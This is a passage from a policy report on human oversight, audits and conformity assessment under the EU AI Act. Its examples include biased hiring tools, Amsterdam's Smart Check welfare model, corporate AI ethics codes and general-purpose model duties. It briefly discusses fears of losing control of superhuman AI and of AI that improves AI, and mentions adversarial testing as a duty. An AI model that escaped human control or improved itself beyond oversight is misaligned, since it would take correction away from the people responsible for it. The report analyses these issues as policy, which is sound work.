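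In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The pay scheme may have encouraged them to do the same in the experiment. The generic hiring model was about 91% accurate in the researchers' tests and the fair one about 85%, so following the discriminatory advice could have been profitable. This makes the experiment less clean as a test of automation bias but more realistic, since recruiters face commercial pressure too.

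The experiment used small statistical models rather than a current language model, which could generate fluent arguments for its recommendation, so the results don't show whether recruiters would question such a system more or less. The European Commission (2025) nevertheless concluded on its policy website that oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may even perpetuate it. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the Commission had called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary". The two statements are compatible only if the other measures do much to prevent discrimination.

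### The charge of humanwashing

If oversight often fails, telling the public that a person is involved can mislead them. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) named this practice after greenwashing. They use the term for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human, without disclosing what that person does or whether it helps.

Wilson and colleagues particularly dislike the phrase "human in the loop". It fits a remotely controlled robot, which sends sensor data to an operator and receives instructions back, but they argue that most AI decision systems contain no such control loop. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed, so a company can use the phrase for a person who controls a system or for one who merely receives its results.

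They also point out that companies have a legal incentive to add a person to the process, because some GDPR protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Green had made a similar point about officials who rubber-stamp decisions. The AI Act's rules are harder to avoid by adding a person. The ranking tool counts as high-risk whether or not a recruiter makes the final decision, and the duty to inform applicants covers systems that only assist.

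According to the paper, readers should ask whether the human is involved in training the system or in its actual decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence supports this. These are good questions for any company that advertises human control. But the paper is an argument about language and doesn't count misleading claims, so it can't show how common humanwashing is. The authors plan to survey and observe people who do this work.

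They also go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The losses were relative to the AI alone. Where the AI was better than people, people working with it still beat people alone by 0.74. A better model can therefore improve the final decisions even when the person and the model together do worse than the model alone.

### What might make oversight work

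The most promising improvement is to divide the work between people and AI. For example, an AI system could check whether applicants have a required licence while recruiters judge unusual careers. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared with both people alone and the better of either alone. The 2024 analysis had included only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few for a firm result. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, took a compatible view in a case study of lending, considering human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

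Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 findings, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 findings. Neither this result nor the one on dividing work proves cause and effect, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Generative AI may give more useful explanations than earlier systems did.

Evidence for training and workload limits is thinner, and the two meta-analyses don't isolate the effect of either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 44% of participants had more than five years' experience and 55% often used decision-support systems, but this general experience evidently wasn't enough. Training on a particular system's typical errors might work better, as might clear rules on when to override it, which the participants wanted. The clearest improvement in that experiment came from changing the AI, which is a reason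 to put more weight on the data requirements in Article 10 than on the person overseeing the system.

Providers could test such measures before a sale. The software company could give recruiters a set of applications with some deliberately wrong recommendations, then count how many of the wrong ones they correct and how many of the right ones they overturn. It could run the test with 72 seconds per application and again with five minutes. The results would give an inspector much better evidence than an organisational chart, and a harmonised standard could require such tests.

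Some arguments for oversight don't depend on accuracy. A rejected applicant may want to explain a five-year gap in their CV to someone who can change the decision. A court may need to know who could have stopped a harmful system. Green, despite his criticism, accepted that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

This case holds only to the extent that the overseer has actual power. Green warned that vendors and agencies can shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto low-level staff. The AI Act offers some protection, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer rather than on the individual recruiter. But an employer could still discipline a recruiter for failing to spot an error in 72 seconds. Logs could help settle who was at fault if they recorded how long recruiters spent on each application and how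 often they overruled the tool. If a recruiter never overruled the tool in six months, it may have been excellent, or the recruiter may never have had a real chance to disagree.

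## What do audits and conformity assessments check?

Before the software company can sell its ranking tool for hiring, it must itself check that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. The Act requires an outside check mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need one under safety law.

### The two routes in Article 43

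The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two routes for systems with a listed use. The first is internal control, which doesn't require anyone outside the provider to see the documentation before the sale. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that its technical documentation meets the legal requirements, and that its development process and plans for monitoring the system after the sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and normally registers the system in an EU database.

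Under the second route, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private testing company, that a member state has approved for this work. It can examine the training and test data and run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for a listed use. The body also audits the quality system periodically.

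| High-risk system | Who assesses it before the sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses internal control |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The same rule, but a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body |
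| Other listed uses, such as education, hiring, welfare, credit and border control | The provider, under internal control |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing safety law, often a notified body |

Providers of biometric systems can't yet use internal control, because the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are unfinished. Manufacturers face a similar obstacle where product law lets them avoid an outside check by following standards. According to the European Parliament and Council, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

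In the Act's preamble, legislators defended self-assessment for most listed uses by saying that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of these systems. That was a fair point in 2024, because an inexperienced outsider could easily approve a biased hiring tool. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

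### One check or repeated checks

A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies its system. If a system continues to learn after the sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argued in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that a single inspection can't settle whether a system that learns or is opaque will continue to meet the requirements. An assessor also needs to examine how the organisation responds to unexpected behaviour, and to return later to check whether it follows its own procedures. Notified bodies do both under the Act's own procedure for outside assessment. Under internal control, the provider assesses its quality system once, and nobody has to audit it again.

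The ranking tool could develop a fault in this gap. If the company regularly retrains it on the careers of people its customers hired, the new data will contain few examples of low-ranked applicants doing well, because those applicants were rarely hired. The tool may then rank similar people even lower. The Act requires the company to monitor the tool after the sale, but no outside auditor routinely checks how well the company does this.

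Jacobs and colleagues work for the German Accreditation Body, which supervises certifiers, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment. They also make a legal argument rather than measuring how many faults each route misses. But they are right about the difference between the procedures, and legislators addressed part of the problem in the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The original Act did not require an assessment of the provider's quality system for AI in regulated products unless product law already did. The Commission proposed adding this assessment but dropping the Act's rules on examining technical documentation and testing the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessors might then inspect only the organisation and never test its AI. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council kept the rules on documentation and testing, and added the quality assessment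 and later surveillance. They did not make these changes for hiring tools and other uses under internal control, where providers assess their own systems.

Another gap is that the Act treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if product law requires an outside check of that product. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that most custom-made medical devices need no such check, even when a similar mass-produced device would. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore don't apply to AI used as a safety component in these custom-made devices.

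### How many notified bodies are there?

The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to keep a public list of bodies notified under the AI Act. There are probably still very few of them. DEKRA (2026), a testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI systems. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, according to Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high-risk biometric systems under AI Act*. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council.

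Accreditation confirms that a company is competent, but doesn't make it a notified body. *Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a national authority must also verify and designate the company, then inform the Commission and the other member states. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess AI medical devices before August 2028. Team-NB's members sell these assessments and would benefit from easier designation, but the timetable is tight for manufacturers too.

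Bodies that already assess products under existing safety law may temporarily assess the AI in those products too, if they have shown that they are independent and competent. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It therefore ends about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so it will mainly help manufacturers that seek an early assessment.

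### What authorities can do after the sale

When companies assess their own systems, oversight depends more on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and data, and its source code if other ways of checking aren't enough. If a system presents a risk, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. They can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

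Authorities can also examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements faces a fine, which partly makes up for the lack of a penalty in Article 6(4). Anyone, including a rejected job applicant, can complain to an authority.

Authorities must be in place to use these powers. As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, counted nine member states that had named both their market surveillance authorities and the authorities that approve notified bodies. Six had named neither, and the position in the other 12 was only partly clear. The institute compiled the list from available information and described it as a work in progress.

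The AI Office has the same role for the systems it supervises. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Office is responsible for it but must assign the work to a notified body, which the provider pays. A national authority that suspects a breach can refer the case to the Office, which then has four months to say whether it will act. The Office can end an investigation by making a company's promises legally binding, and can reopen it if the company breaks them.

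### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A conformity assessment takes place before anyone knows exactly where a system will be used. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It covers all listed uses except those in critical infrastructure.

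The recruitment agency in the earlier example is a private company, so it would normally be exempt from the assessment. A city job centre that used the same tool to select applicants for its own posts would have to carry one out. The right-hand column of this table shows what the job centre might write.

| Required content | Example from the job centre |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Staff use the ranking to decide whom to interview |
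| How long and how often it will use the system | Every vacancy for two years |
| The groups of people likely to be affected | Applicants, especially older people and people with disabilities |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Low rankings for people with career gaps |
| The human oversight measures | A second employee reads a sample of rejected applications |
| What it will do if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the tool and review complaints |

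The deployer sends the results of its Article 27 assessment to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, but it doesn't need the authority's approval. A deployer that is a public authority must also enter a summary in the EU database when it registers its use of the system, unless it is a police, migration, asylum or border authority. Article 27 gives affected people no right to be consulted or to receive the full assessment, though the preamble suggests that deployers could involve representatives of those people.

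The amended law allows deployers to reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. The European Parliament and Council also told the AI Office to produce a questionnaire template, including an automated tool. These changes should save small public bodies time, but a questionnaire makes it easier to fill in every box without learning anything new about the system.

Article 27 is clear about who must do the assessment, what they must record and who receives it, but it is weaker on consequences. The Act sets a standard maximum fine for breaching deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty depends largely on national law. However, the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision. Article 27 also doesn't require a deployer to abandon a system if the assessment reveals a serious risk.

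### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can also pay for an audit that the law doesn't require. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI in an organisation, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and continual improvement. An outside certifier audits the organisation and issues a certificate if its management system meets the standard. Portail Qualité also lists ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the certifiers.

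| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Internal control under the AI Act | Notified body under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | An outside certifier | The provider | An outside body that a member state has approved |
| What do they check? | How the organisation manages AI | The quality system and one AI system's documentation | The quality system and one AI system's documentation |
| Do they test the AI? | Not as part of the certification | The provider relies on its own tests | They can run their own tests |
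| Do they return? | Yes, for regular audits | No | Yes, for periodic audits |
| Can the provider then sell a high-risk system? | No, it still needs a conformity assessment | Yes, for most listed uses | Yes |

A certificate shows that the organisation had the required procedures within the audit's scope, which may cover only part of the company. It doesn't show that a particular product is accurate or fair. Jacobs and colleagues noted that EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, doesn't give them the competence to assess technical systems. For outside assessments under the AI Act, accreditation experts prefer a standard for product certification.

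In the example with 1,000 past applications, the ranking tool rejected 25% of qualified older applicants and 10% of qualified younger ones. A 42001 auditor might confirm that the company had a procedure for measuring bias, had followed it and had reported the result to a manager. The company could keep its certificate without closing the gap if the manager had accepted the risk under the company's own rules.

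ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission rejected it as a basis for Article 17, though the JRC thought some of its clauses could be useful in new European standards. A certified company may therefore have some of the procedures that Article 17 requires, but it has to prove this separately.

The certificate has one advantage over internal control, because it requires an audit by an outsider. The software company could legally sell its tool without one, so a customer might reasonably prefer a competitor with a 42001 certificate, as long as the customer also asked for test results.

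### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

There is little direct evidence on how often audits of AI systems find the faults they should. A good study would give auditors systems with known faults, then count the faults they caught and the false alarms they raised. Without such studies, well-documented failures are useful. One example is Amsterdam's Smart Check, whose developer wanted to find problems.

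The city set out in 2021 to show that AI could detect welfare fraud ethically and effectively, according to the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project. Smart Check used 15 data points to pick out welfare applications that might need investigation, and a city employee then checked those applications, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register.

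The city trained the model on historical data, so if staff had investigated one group more often in the past, the model could learn to do the same. The city tested for bias, found some and revised the model. In its register entry, the city lists age, country of birth and nationality among the characteristics it analysed, and presents the results as an advantage of the new approach for almost all sensitive characteristics.

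It also sought outside advice, including from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, reported that by February 2023 he had informally advised the city for almost two years. He told them he had nearly fallen off his chair when he heard about the plan to assess every welfare application with an algorithm. He saw "very fundamental" and unfixable problems in using the algorithm on real people, according to the Pulitzer Center. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was proud of the system and thought it could make the process more efficient and less biased.

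The pilot ran from April to August 2023, and its results are disputed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists report that some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot and led the city to scrap the system.

Both accounts could be partly right, because a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still treat one group worse. The figures in this table are invented.

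| | Honest men wrongly flagged | Honest women wrongly flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| New model | 30 of 500 (6%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

In a pilot a tenth of that size, the same error rates would mean that the new model made errors about three men and six women. An analyst could report that women fared worse, or that the result was inconclusive because a difference of three people could easily be chance. Fraud is also hard to measure. Investigators find out whether the flagged applicants were honest, but they learn little about the others unless they investigate some of them too.

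One reading of the case is that the safeguards failed. Amsterdam had years to work on the model, tested it, revised it and listened to at least one severe critic, but still didn't produce a system it could show to be fair. Despite the earlier tests, bias appeared in the pilot, when real applicants were already subject to the model. If de Zwart was right, the city should have stopped before then.

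The other reading is that the safeguards worked. The city had said in the register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. It measured the results and abandoned a project it had invested heavily in. A less careful city might have looked only at the drop in false positives and introduced the model for everyone.

The second reading is more convincing for the pilot, and the first for the tests before it. If the city's evaluation was right about false positives, stopping the pilot and returning to the old method meant the city would investigate more honest applicants. The old method may also have had biases that nobody had measured as closely.

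Under the AI Act, a system like Smart Check would probably be high-risk, because the listed uses include decisions about welfare benefits. A city that built one for its own use would be both provider and deployer. From December 2027, the city would carry out the conformity assessment itself, complete the fundamental rights impact assessment and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It would also have to monitor the system in use, but the Act would not require a limited pilot first. An inconclusive bias analysis would not automatically oblige the city to stop.

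## What have companies bound themselves to?

Amsterdam said it would judge Smart Check by the results of its pilot, and it did, although no law required it to. Many companies have also made promises about their own AI, often in human-centric language. Some of these promises set specific tasks for engineers, while others express little more than good intentions.

### What the policies ask of staff

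In 2020, the German engineering group Bosch drew up a *Code of Ethics for AI*, which describes AI as a tool for people and calls for a human arbiter in decisions that affect them. Bosch allows three arrangements, with the same names as in the expert group's guidelines. Under "human-in-command", people use AI only as a tool and decide what to do with its results. Under "human-in-the-loop", they can change the AI's decisions, as a driver can with a parking assistant. Under "human-on-the-loop", engineers set the system's parameters during development and nobody can intervene in the decision. Emergency braking works this way, according to RCR Wireless' *Humans should be arbiters of AI decisions* (2020).

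Human-on-the-loop control makes sense for automatic braking, because a driver would react too late. But an employer could use the same label for a tool that automatically rejects applicants, on the grounds that an engineer once chose the cut-off.

The software company SAP is stricter in places. The third version of its *Global AI Ethics Policy*, in force since 15 June 2026, forbids staff to develop, sell or use AI for purposes including surveillance that targets individuals or groups, the moral scoring of people's social behaviour, and the deanonymisation of data. SAP calls these bans "red lines". The expert group, which included an SAP employee, dropped that term from its guidelines. Companies may be more willing to accept such bans when they write them themselves.

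The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) is a set of numbered requirements for product teams. One goal covers human oversight of every AI system. The team must name the people who will oversee the system, give them what they need to understand and override it, and test whether they can do so.

Merck KGaA, a German health and chemicals company known as EMD in North America, makes a vague commitment in EMD Group's *Our Code of Digital Ethics*. It promises to weigh the options thoroughly in important decisions, with humans at the centre. The German car-parts maker Continental is firmer in tone. Its *Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* requires AI-based decisions to be "always" non-discriminatory, but an engineer can't tell from this how large a gap between age groups is too large.

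The table applies the five questions to the most specific duty found in each of four of these policies. "None stated" means only that the wording of that duty doesn't include an answer, and the company may have other procedures.

| | Bosch | SAP | Microsoft | EMD Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most specific duty | "AI decisions that affect people should not be made without a human arbiter" | "Every use case must complete the AI Use Case Impact Assessment" | Test whether people can carry out oversight "in realistic conditions of system use" | "Humans are always at the center of this assessment" |
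| Who must act? | No one in particular | The team behind the use case | The product team | "We", the company |
| What must they do? | Keep a human arbiter, in one of three forms | Assess the use at the start of development | Set a method and release criteria, then test a near-release version | Weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each option |
| What record proves it? | None stated | The completed assessment | The documented method, criteria and results | None stated |
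| Who checks? | None stated | A steering committee, in select cases | Named reviewers, plus a central office for sensitive uses | None stated |
| What follows from failure? | None stated | The project must stop if it crosses a red line | The team must plan how to manage the gap | None stated |

SAP's duty comes from the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023), a guide for its staff and partners that was updated in May 2026. Anyone affected by an SAP system can also raise concerns anonymously through a reporting tool. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* adds that SAP requires extra testing when people supervise a system less closely.

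Microsoft's oversight test goes further than Article 14, which doesn't explicitly require a test. Suppose a team decides that recruiters must spot 60% of a hiring tool's wrong rankings, and they spot only 40%. The team must then consult the reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap until it can be closed. The team doesn't have to postpone the release, so the product could still go on sale even if the test shows that oversight doesn't work.

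The same standard also covers systems that may serve some groups worse than others. Teams must set a maximum difference in performance between groups, which can be "absolute or relative". They can choose which to use, and that choice decided whether the ranking tool in the earlier example passed. But they must also tell customers about any remaining differences that may exceed the maximum, which would be useful to the recruitment agency.

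Microsoft has since rewritten the standard. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, with core requirements and extra ones for cases such as AI agents. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten per working day, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. These figures show that the procedure is in use, but not how many products changed as a result.

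SAP sells tools much like the one in this report's running example. In a brief on its Joule Agents, SAP (2026) classifies agents that screen and rank job candidates as high-risk. Users can review, override and reverse an agent's actions, and can always complete the task without AI. SAP executive Philipp Herzig told FutureCIO (2026) that humans must always be the last decision-maker. That is a stronger promise than the right to reverse an action, because if an agent has already sent 300 rejections, a recruiter can reverse them only after the applicants have read them.

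### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

These policies mostly concern products that companies already sell. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, applied similar language to AI that would far exceed human abilities. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) announced a new research team on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had barred Microsoft from pursuing human-level general AI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. The companies had renegotiated the deal by the time of the team's launch, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

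Suleyman promised AI that would always serve people and humanity, based on "a non-negotiable human-centrism". The two main limits he named were that systems would tend to specialise in a field such as medicine and would have "real restrictions on autonomy". He argued that specialised systems are easier to contain and align. His main example was a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, while doctors solved about 20%.

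In the essay, Suleyman also admitted, with unusual frankness for a product announcement, that nobody he had met, including AI developers and safety researchers, had a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than them. Yet he described humanist superintelligence as AI that always serves human interests, "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". He can't guarantee this while the problem of control remains unsolved.

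The limits aren't concrete obligations either. The essay doesn't specify which fields are off limits, how many steps a system may take without approval, or who could order the team to stop. One of its three applications, a personal companion that helps everyone learn, work and feel supported, isn't very specialised. Suleyman was more specific about priorities. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

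Microsoft's record since then is mixed. Its 2026 transparency report describes MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model for tasks such as writing and general assistance, which fits poorly with a preference for specialised systems. But the company also adopted a policy for emotionally sensitive conversations, which bears directly on the companion that Suleyman proposed. It requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour by AI and sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft also updated its framework for the most capable models to clarify how it tracks loss of control, but said the changes did not reflect a shift in operational policy.

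Suleyman has continued to warn about losing control of AI. In September 2026 he criticised how the AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude, saying the method could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, pointed out that Microsoft was meanwhile racing to develop frontier AI and bringing AI agents to Windows 11. The warnings may be sincere, but a public limit on AI self-improvement would be better evidence of Microsoft's commitment.

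### Do principles change engineering practice?

Lombana Diaz and Welsch cite an assessment of 2,972 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, in which only 12.4%, or about 370, had a policy to ensure human oversight. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) cites a survey in which more than 75% of respondents who used responsible AI tools for risk management said the tools had helped with matters such as privacy and trust. Neither figure shows that products became safer, because they measure only whether companies had policies and what respondents thought of the tools.

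A 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the effect of a code more directly. The researchers gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The instruction had no observed effect on participants' answers compared with those of a control group.

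This result is evidence against codes that rely on staff to read and remember them. It matches the later finding that a warning about discrimination didn't change how recruiters and bankers used biased AI advice. But the participants answered hypothetical questions, and nobody reviewed their work or could delay a product. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a procedure like Microsoft's, in which a team must file results and answer to reviewers.

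Interviews help explain why such procedures can also fail. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when product launches took priority, and to express ethical aims in the metrics their companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and those who raised problems took personal risks. The interviews can't show how common these obstacles are, but they suggest that a policy needs measurable release criteria and reviewers whom the launch team can't ignore.

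A better study would compare similar products with and without a mandatory review and count the faults that users later found. Companies hold most of the necessary data. Microsoft, for example, could publish how many of its 450 sensitive-use reviews led to a design change, a delay or a refusal.

### How a voluntary policy can come to bind

Outsiders can sometimes hold a company to its own policy, most simply through a contract. SAP requires its "endorsed" partners to follow its AI ethics policy and undergo its assessment, but only recommends the policy to other relevant partners. It is more careful with customers, promising "reasonable efforts" to deliver systems that comply with its principles and making customers solely responsible for using those systems lawfully and for their intended purpose.

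A recruitment agency with enough bargaining power could make the supplier's bias tests a term of the contract and claim compensation if the supplier skipped them. Rejected applicants would usually have no claim under that contract, because they didn't sign it.

Public buyers can do the same through procurement. Amsterdam drew up standard clauses for buying algorithms, which later served as a basis for EU model clauses on AI. The model clauses for high-risk systems cover subjects such as risk management, data and human oversight. A city that puts these clauses in a contract now can demand some of the AI Act's protections before December 2027.

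Consumer law can bind companies to their public statements. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that breaks a code of conduct it claims to follow may be engaging in a misleading practice. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' decisions. A company's own policy may not count as a code of conduct under this rule, but the directive also forbids misleading claims about the extent of a trader's commitments. The directive doesn't protect business customers, who make up most of SAP's market.

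Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched it on. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the feature was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The regulator didn't need an AI law to act, because the company had made a specific promise that could be checked.

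Investors can also sue over false statements, but general ethical language gives them weak grounds. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, broke the ethics code the company had promoted. In 2017 a US appeals court ruled against them, partly because it considered the code aspirational. Factual claims are riskier for companies. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 in penalties to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

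These cases give companies an incentive to avoid specific commitments, because the policies most useful to engineers are also the most likely to create legal risk. Bosch's statement that a human arbiter "should" take part in decisions would be hard to enforce in court. A public promise to test every product with real overseers would be much easier to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might advise against making it.

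### Marketing or preparation for the law?

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing can find support in the companies' policies. SAP says that ethical AI builds trust, speeds up adoption and creates a competitive advantage. These commercial benefits give companies a reason to publicise principles that require little of them. Humanist superintelligence has its own Microsoft-branded magazine, The Humanist Review (2026), which reached its second issue in November.

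The companies say they started early and trained their staff for duties that later became law. Bosch announced that it had chosen to deal with the ethical questions before binding EU standards arrived, and planned to include its code in a training programme. SAP lists "regulatory readiness" among the benefits of its policy. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that years of internal practice had left it well prepared to comply with new rules.

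The best evidence for this view comes from Microsoft. Its 2022 standard requires overseers to have almost the same abilities as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, such as remaining aware of automation bias. Microsoft probably drew on the Commission's April 2021 proposal, which contained a similar list. Its product teams were working with a version of the legal requirement two years before legislators adopted the Act.

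The charge that these commitments are marketing fits EMD's general promises better than Microsoft's numbered requirements. But even for Microsoft and SAP, the argument that the commitments prepare companies for regulation is strongest where the law now requires the same thing. A company that dropped its impact assessments for high-risk systems would soon struggle to meet the Act's risk management requirements. Microsoft's realistic tests of human oversight go beyond Article 14, so customers might never find out if it dropped them.

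## How do the EU rules deal with catastrophic risks?

A recruitment agency can ask for a hiring tool's error rates, but it has little chance of finding out whether the language model inside the tool could help someone build a biological weapon. If it could, most of the victims would probably be people who had never used the model. The AI Act comes closest to dealing with catastrophic risk in its separate chapter on general-purpose models, which includes extra duties for the most capable ones.

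### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use, so it did not suit a language model that could write a poem or rank job applicants. Slovenia, France and Czechia, which led the member states' negotiations in turn, drafted rules for general-purpose AI, and the Council adopted a version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council had started work a year before the release, so ChatGPT added political momentum to rules that were already being drafted. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) instead attributes the rules to the sensation that ChatGPT caused.

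Supporters of duties for foundation models argued that only a model's developer can fix many of its faults. A company that sells a ranking tool can't retrain the language model inside it, and a fault in the model can reach every product built on it. The AI Now Institute, a research group best known for its work on discrimination and corporate power, made this case in April 2023 with dozens of other experts. The Future of Life Institute, which is more concerned with catastrophic risk, also campaigned for these duties. The European Parliament included them in its position that June.

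Opponents wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France and Germany also had their own developers to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The three governments' argument works fairly well for hiring, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the model. It works badly for cyberattacks, because attackers won't comply with requirements such as conformity assessments.

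Legislators reached a compromise in December 2023. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Only providers of models with systemic risk have further obligations, and they can use a code of practice to show how they meet them.

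### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

The Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to people or society. The harm must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services that use the model.

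Since capabilities are hard to measure, legislators added a numerical test. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

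6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

This model is over the threshold. Training a model with half as many parameters on the same data would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below it.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its test results or number of users, and it can change the threshold. It needs these powers because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a company can work out before training ends whether its model will meet it.

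### The duties in Article 55

Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, an overview from a certification company, lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They come from Article 55:

- **Evaluate the model** with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- **Assess and reduce systemic risks** that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
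- **Track and report serious incidents** to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay.
- **Protect the model and its physical infrastructure** with adequate cybersecurity.

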